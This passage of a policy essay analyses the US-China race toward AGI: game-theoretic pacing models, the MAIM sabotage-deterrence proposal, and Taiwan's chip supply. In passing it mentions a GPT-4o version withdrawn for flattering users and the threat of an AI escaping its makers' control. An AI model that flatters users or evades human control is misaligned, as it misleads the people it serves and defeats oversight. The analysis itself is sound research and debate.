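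Governments can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the cost is 5, the lower value, and each country sticks to its choice until AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, restraint is stable as long as a steady pace earns at least about 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50 percent chance, it has to earn at least 7 more. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when governments think AGI is close.

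Another RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes sabotage among the choices. In the simplest version, the United States and China each move once. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has a reason to sabotage the other, so both do. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, so its effect seems to depend on what the players can do to each other between rounds. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up for both countries, such as the misuse of AI or its spread to other states.

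### The argument over pacing in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to accept evaluators too, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

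President Trump rejected the idea. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he said in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote, and he insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

Amodei's three steps would use up different amounts of the American lead. Evaluators might delay a release by days or weeks, and a country six months ahead would still be ahead after that. A slower pace across the American industry would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from rushing each other, but every month of it could bring China a month closer. With international cooperation, the United States would lose little of its lead if China slowed down as well. Trump's objection is therefore strongest against slowing the American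 industry without international cooperation.

A more basic problem with treating a lead as a safety margin is that the leader may never use it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. A president who believes that winning is everything could respond to an 18-month lead by trying to extend it to 24 months. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built superintelligence, or that Washington could then impose its preferred safety rules without unacceptable consequences. An American monopoly might also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

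Another RAND proposal would be useful whether the lead is narrow or wide. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of the race, rather than try to win the race or slow it. These measures would do little about an AI system that escaped its makers' control.

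### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite position to Amodei. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI, when neither government knows what the other has or how it would react in a crisis. She therefore favours fast and visible progress. Companies could keep their code secret and would only need to publish test results and disclose how much compute they used.

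Kreps also expects AGI to prevent mistakes. A government considering a blockade could use it to forecast the economic damage and the other side's response. If both governments' systems followed shared methods, their forecasts might agree well enough to give diplomats a common starting point. She accepts that shared systems could reinforce a false assumption and that leaders might trust them too much.

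The collection's editors contrast her view with that of Miles Brundage, who thinks speed is itself the danger. He offers evidence that competition already makes companies less careful. In some cases they used to hold finished models back for many months, while the reports on newer ones describe outside testing that lasted days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. In 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

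These examples show that companies cut corners, but not that this makes war more likely. Brundage acknowledges that some testing is shorter because companies have more experience, but he thinks that if experience were the full explanation, they would have fixed more of the known faults before release.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to Brundage. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both. A leader that learns its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions, while one that learns it is far ahead can take more. Openness therefore has its worst effect when the lead is narrow. But Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with accidents, while Kreps is concerned with wars that begin in misunderstanding, and publishing test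 results could make such wars less likely but accidents more likely.

Kreps and Brundage also assume different timetables. Kreps estimates that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty for her proposal to shorten. If Brundage's forecast for the end of 2027 is right, that period will be short anyway, and her proposal would add only openness. But openness is harder to get in a close race because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, racing encourages secrecy.

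### Why a wide lead could be worse

Near-equality may persuade both governments to accept rules. In a commentary, African Futures and Innovation puts the American lead at seven months, treats this as practically equal, and calls it good news. It argues that nuclear weapons were used only when a single country had them, and that the superpowers built a system to limit their spread after the Soviet Union caught up.

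The dates support this only in part. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 and the first treaty restricting nuclear tests was signed in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Soviet numbers were much closer by 1972, when the two countries signed the first agreement to limit long-range missiles. The ability to retaliate at all may have mattered more than equal numbers, and China has that ability whatever happens in AI.

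A leader might also persuade its rival to hold back by offering something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can last without outside enforcement if both sides gain from continuing it. That depends partly on the size of the gap, because a leader that is barely ahead has little to offer and one that is far ahead may see no need to share.

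Whether a follower behaves recklessly depends partly on how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A wide lead is safer against such a follower because catching up is harder. But China is not a weak follower, and its hostility could grow. A Chinese government that thought American victory would be as bad as a disaster would have little to lose by deploying an unsafe system, even from far behind.

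The follower's other option is to attack. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that a state unsure of winning the race has an incentive to eliminate its rival first. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear-armed states would be reluctant to go to war over something that looks harmless, and that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

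A fast-growing lead may be more dangerous than one that is already wide. In the earlier example of preventive attack, where war costs 1, the declining state fights if its chance of winning is about to fall from 45 to 20 percent. Suppose instead that its chance has already dropped to 20 percent and will be 15 percent next year. The state has then lost most of what an attack could have protected. It would wait, since fighting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.35.

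The dangerous period in this example is the move from a narrow lead to a wide one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to widen the American lead to allow more time for safety work. If chip controls were expected to give the United States an 18-month lead in two years, Chinese leaders would have those two years to prevent it, and sabotage would be less damaging to them than war.

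## Could threats of sabotage keep the rivalry stable?

If sabotage would harm China less than war would, the threat of it might deter the United States from trying to pull ahead. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that no great power will let a rival build an AI that could dominate it, so each will sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one.

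### The proposal

A government would act out of fear that a rival could use a vastly superior AI to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger every country, including the rival's allies. The clearest warning of either danger is AI doing AI research with no human involvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion".

The response would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

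Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, even if no one adopts it as policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give several reasons in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units would spy on rival laboratories and prepare attacks anyway, because that is their job.

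MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, and Delaney estimates that the prediction has about a 25 percent chance of being right. He multiplies three probabilities: a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage or open attack, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the result would be 51 percent. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, but admits that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

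To make this situation safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allowing inspections, so that nobody mistakes a data centre that runs chatbots for one that is automating research. Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but more stable forms need verification and enforcement. Without a treaty, the United States and China would probably be left with something close to the minimal form.

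### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would disable a rival's AI project if it detected the project and judged it dangerous, and the rival, expecting this, doesn't start. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM therefore requires the state to judge what a project might lead to.

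| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that might bring dominance or escape control |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the capability exists |
| Evidence available | Satellites and radar detect missiles | Spies, satellites and perhaps inspectors provide partial clues |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Delays or ruins the project |
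| What stability requires | Weapons that can survive an attack | AI projects that stay open to attack |

Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear trigger, reliable warning and near-certain retaliation. They find that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three.

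Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons was only a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM doesn't require retaliation or knowing who attacked, because the risk of losing a project can itself deter. They aim only to hold off a destabilising race for some years, until something more verifiable can replace MAIM. They think American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel, but China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

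Hendrycks and Khoja call this sort of sabotage "preemption". In the usual terms it is preventive, because a laboratory that automates its research is not about to attack anyone, and preventive action is harder to justify in law. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their answer is more persuasive if the rival is seeking dominance than if it only wants a better coding assistant, but the same research can serve both purposes.

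### Detecting a bid for dominance

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks neither government could observe the other well enough for threats of sabotage to keep the rivalry stable. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. American officials might mistake this for a sprint towards superintelligence and order sabotage. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms leave fewer visible traces than new data centres. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 partly for this reason.

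False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because real bids for dominance would be rare. As an invented example, suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of making a bid in any given year. Intelligence agencies notice a real bid 90 percent of the time, but also raise an alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. About two in three alarms would then be false. If inspections cut that 10 percent to 1 percent, only about one alarm in six would be false, which is why inspections matter so much to the proposal.

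Monitoring can itself cause trouble, because a spy who learns how close a laboratory is to automating its research may also learn how it got that far, and the victim can't tell whether the aim was to watch or to steal. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress. Monitoring is probably easier for China, since American laboratories are less secure and easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although many Chinese companies publish their models.

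Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say any race to superintelligence has these problems. They are right about where the danger comes from, but a government that has prepared to sabotage its rival can do more harm, and sooner, in response to a false alarm. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds this circular. A government can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and under the proposal it would see that activity only after the threat had secured inspections. The government could instead threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist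 such blackmail.

### Choosing a threshold

Even a government that could see everything its rival was doing wouldn't necessarily know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney describe a problem of "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting the threshold at AI that does all AI research by itself. Claude's growing role at Anthropic illustrates the difficulty, because people still supervised even the research that it "led". An official in Beijing waiting for full automation would have had no reason to act in August 2026, and might have little time to act once it arrived.

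MIRI objects that this threshold is the latest possible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence, and that if progress were faster, governments could agree on an earlier threshold and enforce it with the same inspections. But a model that improves at ordinary programming probably also improves at AI research, and developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. MIRI would therefore set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but such an early threshold would delay many of AI's benefits.

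Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Similarly, Delaney argues that Russia is restrained by not knowing exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. But both examples involve acts that everyone already regards as hostile, whereas training a better model is ordinary business. Companies would therefore keep approaching an unclear limit even if their government didn't want to test it.

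### Disabling a large programme

According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Less violent attacks may achieve little more than delay, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. MIRI reports that in a few tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted AI development.

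The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a country from pursuing a project. Suppose the project costs 10 and success would be worth 100. If sabotage stops it 80 percent of the time, trying is still worth 20 on average, twice what it costs. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 percent of the time for the project to be worth less on average than it costs. Rehman and colleagues make the related point that giving up a project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage.

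The threat could be made stronger by adding punishment.

If the saboteur also threatened damage worth 40 outside the AI industry, sabotage would need to work only a little more than half the time. MIRI expects MAIM to drift towards attacks on things other than AI, and thinks this would make escalation much harder to control.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Threats against the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones, and protecting its projects would take money away from research. If it refused all inspections and pressed on despite mild sabotage, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These effects would make the race slower and states' intentions clearer, but they would not stop it. Full deterrence requires sabotage that almost always works, because the high stakes that would make China willing to attack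 would also make the United States willing to continue despite the risk.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that no threat can deter states from racing for a prize that gives the winner everything. If Fearon is right that AI can't give a state that kind of victory over a nuclear power, states have less reason to race, and their rivals have less reason to risk a war to stop them.

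### Secrecy and hardening

A developer that fears sabotage will want to hide its work, spread it out and protect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing, warn that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they call dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

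The proposed remedy is for both sides to leave their projects somewhat exposed. Burdette and Demelash advise the opposite, dispersing and hardening data centres, and Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller would all rely on resilience too. Leaving projects exposed also conflicts somewhat with another aim of Hendrycks and colleagues, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can easily enter may be easy for others to enter too.

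Supporters of resilience expect a frightened government to give up when mild sabotage stops working, while supporters of MAIM expect it to use more force. The American bombing of Iran's buried plant at Fordow supports the second view, though Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons.

### Threatening a nuclear power

Sabotage could bring retaliation much worse than the loss of a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination later to a risk of nuclear war now. If American officials expected that choice, China's threat of sabotage would not deter them. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" with little result, so Washington might dismiss a sincere one as a bluff.

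Defenders reply that an attacker can begin with small, deniable acts and escalate gradually, which shows resolve without inviting massive retaliation. But the easier an act is to deny, the less well it works as a signal. Hendrycks and Khoja say early sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. American engineers would recognize that warning only if they could tell Chinese sabotage from a software fault or a criminal attack, and then Washington would know whom to punish.

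A threat also works only if both governments understand the situation in roughly the same way, and there was little sign of this in late 2026. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Xi had himself warned about losing control of AI, but Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese government regarded calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Beijing might therefore interpret an American demand for restraint as an attempt to gain an advantage in the race.

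### What a narrow lead changes

A narrow lead gives the follower less reason to attack at first, because the follower can still hope to catch up. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a gap of only months would give little protection once AI research was fully automated.

The danger depends on how long the automated stage lasts. Suppose the American lead is seven months and full automation leads to superintelligence in six. The United States would then finish before China began its own automated stage. If Chinese agencies took three months to detect the project and another month to convince their leaders, China would have two months to threaten, wait for an answer and act. If the stage lasted only six weeks, it would end before China had detected the project.

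If it lasted 18 months, China would automate its own research in the seventh month, and both countries would be past the threshold for the next 11. Each would then have reason to sabotage the other and know its own project was vulnerable. This might encourage a joint slowdown, but it could also produce what Arnold calls a preemptive spiral, in which each government attacks because it expects the other to.

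Sabotage can also change who is ahead. If an attack set the United States back ten months while China kept working, a seven-month American lead would become a three-month Chinese lead. With a two-year lead, the United States would still be 14 months ahead. In a close race, American officials would have reason to see sabotage as an attempt to win, even if Beijing said it was trying to preserve a balance, and they would have reason to inflict a similar delay on China. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI. Such a limit would make the threat much easier to accept, but without verification Washington would have to trust China to observe it.

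The most plausible result is a long exchange of low-level sabotage in which both countries keep building AI, but more slowly than they otherwise would. This resembles what MIRI saw in its exercises and the equilibrium in Root's simplest model. It could be stable for a time, but it would not stop either side from reaching superintelligence, and both governments would be more suspicious by the time they reached it.

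### One exchange through the four levels

Imagine that an American company six months ahead of its Chinese competitors announces that AI now does nearly all of its research.

The two governments first use economic pressure. China asks for details, gets none and restricts mineral exports, and the United States tightens its chip controls. The dispute could end here if the company let outside inspectors confirm that people still directed the work, or if Chinese intelligence concluded that China would catch up anyway. The governments could also discuss the dispute in their "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though neither is obliged to disclose what its companies are building.

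If Beijing remains afraid, it covertly sabotages the project and sets it back by two months, which cuts the American lead to four months. Once US agencies blame China, the president can accept the delay quietly and improve security, or retaliate with sabotage. Secrecy helps here because neither government has to explain its restraint to an angry public. One reader of Delaney's essay suggests that sabotage could even take the place of more violent retaliation. A direct line between the two armed forces might also help. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a proposed hotline for AI incidents, which came out of talks between experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Neither government had formally adopted it. The escalation can probably best be stopped at this stage, unless the sabotage kills people or spreads to hospitals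 or the power grid.

If the company moves its work to a heavily protected site and further sabotage fails, China could threaten an open strike. But Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not be sure that a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional warhead, so Chinese leaders would have to count on American commanders waiting to find out. China might instead choose a target outside the United States, or give up. The United States might also use force first, by bombing a Chinese data centre in response to the sabotage. After a limited strike, the attacker could announce that it had finished, and the victim could respond with a similar strike and accept a ceasefire. Iran and the United States did roughly this in June 2025, but only the United States had nuclear weapons.

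General war would follow if either side mistook a limited strike for the start of a larger one, or hit forces that the other needed for nuclear retaliation. Both governments would still have strong reasons to stop before using nuclear weapons, since neither could expect to disarm the other. But by then they would be fighting over their losses and Taiwan as well as AI. An offer to pause the American project might have satisfied Beijing at the beginning, but it might no longer be enough.

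## Could Taiwan and the supply of chips draw the two countries into war?

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even if neither cared about AI. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons and declines to say whether it would defend the island. Taiwan also makes most of the chips behind the American lead in AI, so an attack would change the AI balance even if China attacked for other reasons.

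### What American AI gets from Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from 64 to 97 percent, depending on what they count. In January 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Taiwan made 97 percent of "high-end chips", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy, says Bessent*. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* gives about 90 percent for the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. *DeepSeek and Taiwan* cites a 2024 source that gives 64 percent for "high-density" logic chips. Epoch AI finds that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.

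An AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the logic chip to fast memory. TSMC controls nearly all of the main type, CoWoS. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI. If Taiwan's factories had stopped that year, AI companies could have outbid phone makers for logic chips made elsewhere, but they would have struggled to get them packaged. AI is also using up the spare logic capacity. It takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, and analysts expect 86 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

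TSMC's first factory in Arizona is increasing production and earning a profit. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned to start installing equipment in its second factory there in late 2026 and in its third in September 2027. The second factory should begin production in the second half of 2027, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, ABD'deki 165 milyar dolarlık yatırımını büyütecek*, but TSMC will keep developing its newest processes in Taiwan. The company has raised its planned American spending to $265 billion but has not given a construction timetable for the latest additions, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*.

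Most chips made at TSMC's Arizona site have to go to Taiwan for packaging. The first packaging plant in Arizona is unlikely to reach mass production before 2028, according to MForum.ru's *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026), a trade report based on industry sources. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, but Taiwan has called that shift impossible.

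China has made less progress towards replacing Taiwan's best chips. The congressional commission USCC reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies still faced critical limits in making logic chips, memory and chipmaking equipment, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Losing Taiwan's output would therefore seriously harm both countries' AI industries.

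### Does AI make an attack more likely?

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that they could. For years, many people thought Taiwan's chip factories protected it, because a war would deprive China of their output as well. American export controls have weakened this protection by cutting China off from the best of that output. If Chinese leaders also came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, attacking Taiwan would offer them both control of the island and a way to set back American AI.

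This incentive would be temporary, because an attack would do less damage to American AI once the United States depended less on Taiwan's chip industry. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that it can gain any meaningful independence from that industry before 2030. A Chinese government that wanted to use Taiwan against the American lead would therefore have a reason to act within a few years, and this kind of time limit makes preventive attack tempting.

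But such an attack would badly hurt China. It would lose whatever it still bought from TSMC's customers, and Washington would almost certainly end all remaining chip sales and crack down on smuggling. China also could not count on capturing the factories. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay whose author disclaims expertise on China, predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in a shooting war. Even an undamaged factory would need foreign machines, spare parts and the cooperation of its engineers.

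The essay leaves open which country would come out ahead in compute if China attacked Taiwan. The United States buys far more chips from Taiwan, so it has more to lose. But it would keep its existing chips, the Arizona factory and whatever Intel could produce, while China would have to rely on its own inferior chips. An attack aimed at catching up could leave China about as far behind as before, with AI progressing more slowly overall.

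Export restrictions affect this calculation, perhaps unintentionally. The more Nvidia chips China can buy, the larger its stake in the survival of Taiwan's factories, so each new restriction reduces that stake. Because restrictions also keep China weaker in AI, an American government that wanted both a long lead and a safe Taiwan would have to give up some of one for the other, at least until it had factories of its own.

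Many explanations of the danger don't mention AI. McKinney and Harris (2024) judged a Chinese invasion likely within ten years because nearly everything that used to deter Beijing had weakened, and because events in China, Taiwanese politics and worsening relations with Washington had given Beijing less reason to be patient. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think politics will remain the most important consideration, since the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification. They point out that Beijing might think talk of AGI is exaggerated, and that China's weak economy and its army's corruption scandals and lack of combat experience are reasons to wait.

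In late 2026 this political explanation fitted the evidence best. There was little sign that Chinese leaders expected AGI soon, and without that belief, setting back American laboratories is a weak reason to start a war. But if Chinese leaders already thought the case for war was almost evenly balanced for other reasons, the damage to American AI could persuade them to attack.

AI may have a stronger effect on Washington. A president who thought the AI race would determine which country dominated the century would be more willing to fight for Taiwan's chip factories. That should help deter China, but if deterrence failed, the United States would have a reason to escalate early, before it ran short of chips. As the Arizona site grew, the United States would have less reason to escalate early and somewhat less interest in defending Taiwan.

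### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships would stop and inspect vessels bound for Taiwan. Beijing could call this law enforcement or "customs control", leaving Washington and Taipei to decide whether to escalate, as *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* explains. Inspections at sea would not directly stop chips, which are light and usually leave by air. Taiwan is more vulnerable to disruptions in its fuel supply. It imports nearly all its energy, and chip factories can't tolerate power cuts, so even delays to gas tankers could reduce production.

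A quarantine would leave the factories standing, so China could offer to lift it in return for concessions. The essay on war timelines suggests that Washington might loosen export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's technology, as part of a settlement. If China acted to improve its position in AI, a quarantine would be its most promising method, because it might end up with more chips rather than just leaving the United States with fewer. But a threat to Taiwan's factories hurts every country that buys from them and could unite those countries against Beijing.

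A blockade would be much closer to open war. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes Chinese ships and aircraft cutting off sea and air traffic for weeks or months. In this scenario, China would probably also fire missiles at targets in Taiwan and might seize outlying islands. American and Taiwanese officers think China could begin a blockade within "a matter of hours", according to Focus Taiwan's *China could invade Taiwan with 'little advance warning'* (2025). New chips would stop leaving the island, though production could recover if the blockade ended before anyone damaged the factories.

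An invasion would affect AI for the longest of the three. The essay on war timelines cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's output of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. An invasion is also the hardest of the three for China. The Pentagon says that the Chinese navy almost certainly lacks enough ships and aircraft to transport a large landing force, although it trains with civilian ferries that might make up some of the shortfall. An invasion is the most likely of the three to bring American forces into direct combat with Chinese ones, and so to raise the nuclear risk.

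### How long would a halt take to erase the lead?

If Taiwan's exports stopped, American laboratories would keep their lead at first, because chips already installed would keep working and companies could move some of them from serving customers to research. The halt would erode the lead only as Chinese compute grew and American compute did not.

The Institute for Progress's estimates allow a rough calculation of when China would catch up. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three months. Copying already gives China back about half of the 13 months. If copying kept saving China that much time, China would draw level once the American compute advantage had shrunk by two doublings, from sixteenfold to fourfold.

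The world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how long China would need to catch up with the United States if its compute grew at that pace or more slowly. The last column assumes that factories outside Taiwan let American compute grow by 30 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of Chinese compute | Time to draw level if American compute stops growing | Time to draw level if it grows 30 percent a year |
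|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 17 months | 2 years |
| 2-fold | 2 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 years | 9.7 years |

The first row is very generous to China, which would also be short of imported chips and memory. The shortest of these times is probably too short, since a country close behind the leader has less to copy. But the relation between compute and months of lead comes from a period of rapid growth and might not hold during a halt. A reasonable guess is that China would need at least two years to catch up, and might never do so if its factories did worse than expected.

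A brief interruption would matter much less. If Taiwan's exports stopped for three months while Chinese compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the United States would lose a little over one month of its lead. A quarantine of a few weeks would have almost no visible effect on the performance of new models.

An attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American laboratory that was about to automate its research. The laboratory would already have its chips and could finish in far less than two years. Sabotaging its data centres would take effect much sooner. A halt in supply could help China in a contest lasting five or ten years, but Beijing would then also have time to improve its own chips without a war.

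### Chip controls and the oil embargo of 1941

Critics of American export controls sometimes compare them to the oil embargo before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and American officials soon used the freeze to stop oil sales. Japan had been getting about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Its navy had enough oil in stock for perhaps two years, and less if it had to fight. Naval leaders argued that if war was coming, Japan should start it while its ships still had fuel. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

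The comparison shows how economic pressure can create a commitment problem. Washington meant its measures to restrain Japan, but they weakened Japan's position each month it waited. Japanese leaders went to war even though many of them doubted they could win a long one. Chip controls could have a similar effect if Chinese leaders thought that falling behind in AI would leave them unable to resist American coercion.

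But chips differ from oil in ways that make such desperation less likely. Japan's navy used up its oil reserves day by day, whereas a data centre can use the same chips for years, so new controls slow the growth of China's computing power without taking away what it already has. Japan produced very little oil at home, but China makes its own AI chips, though worse ones. And an occupier that repaired the Dutch oil fields could use their oil, while TSMC's factories would be of little use to an occupier without foreign suppliers.

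Chinese behaviour in 2026 also looks unlike Japan's. Beijing held back many of the Nvidia H200s that Washington had approved for sale. A government that felt strangled would not turn away deliveries. China can also retaliate in a way Japan could not, because American industry needs Chinese rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. WXXI News' *China's leader warns Trump* (2026) recounts that when tariffs reached triple digits in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of these metals, and the two governments then agreed a truce. By then, three years of chip controls had led China to retaliate economically but not to attack.

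The political setting of the oil embargo was also different. Japan was already fighting a war in China, and the United States insisted that it withdraw. The United States attaches no such demand to its chip controls, which makes them less humiliating but leaves Beijing with no clear concession to offer in return for their removal. The Pentagon reports that China condemned American competitive measures, including export controls, as deliberately provocative and intended to suppress its development. A total ban that included spare parts for Chinese chip factories would be closer to the oil embargo, because those factories need a steady supply of parts.

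The 1941 oil embargo on Japan may be a better guide to how Americans would react to a blockade of Taiwan. Like Japan then, the United States would be losing a vital import and watching its advantage shrink, and it would have a powerful fleet it could use to restore the supply. The chips it had already installed would give it more time than Japan had. But Taiwan would be running out of fuel, so American leaders might have only weeks to decide whether to use the fleet.

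### What Beijing intends

American assessments distinguish China's preparations for a war over Taiwan from a decision to fight one. The Pentagon's report says China expects to be able to fight and win such a war by the end of 2027. It adds that Chinese leaders remained unsure whether their forces could take the island while holding off the United States.

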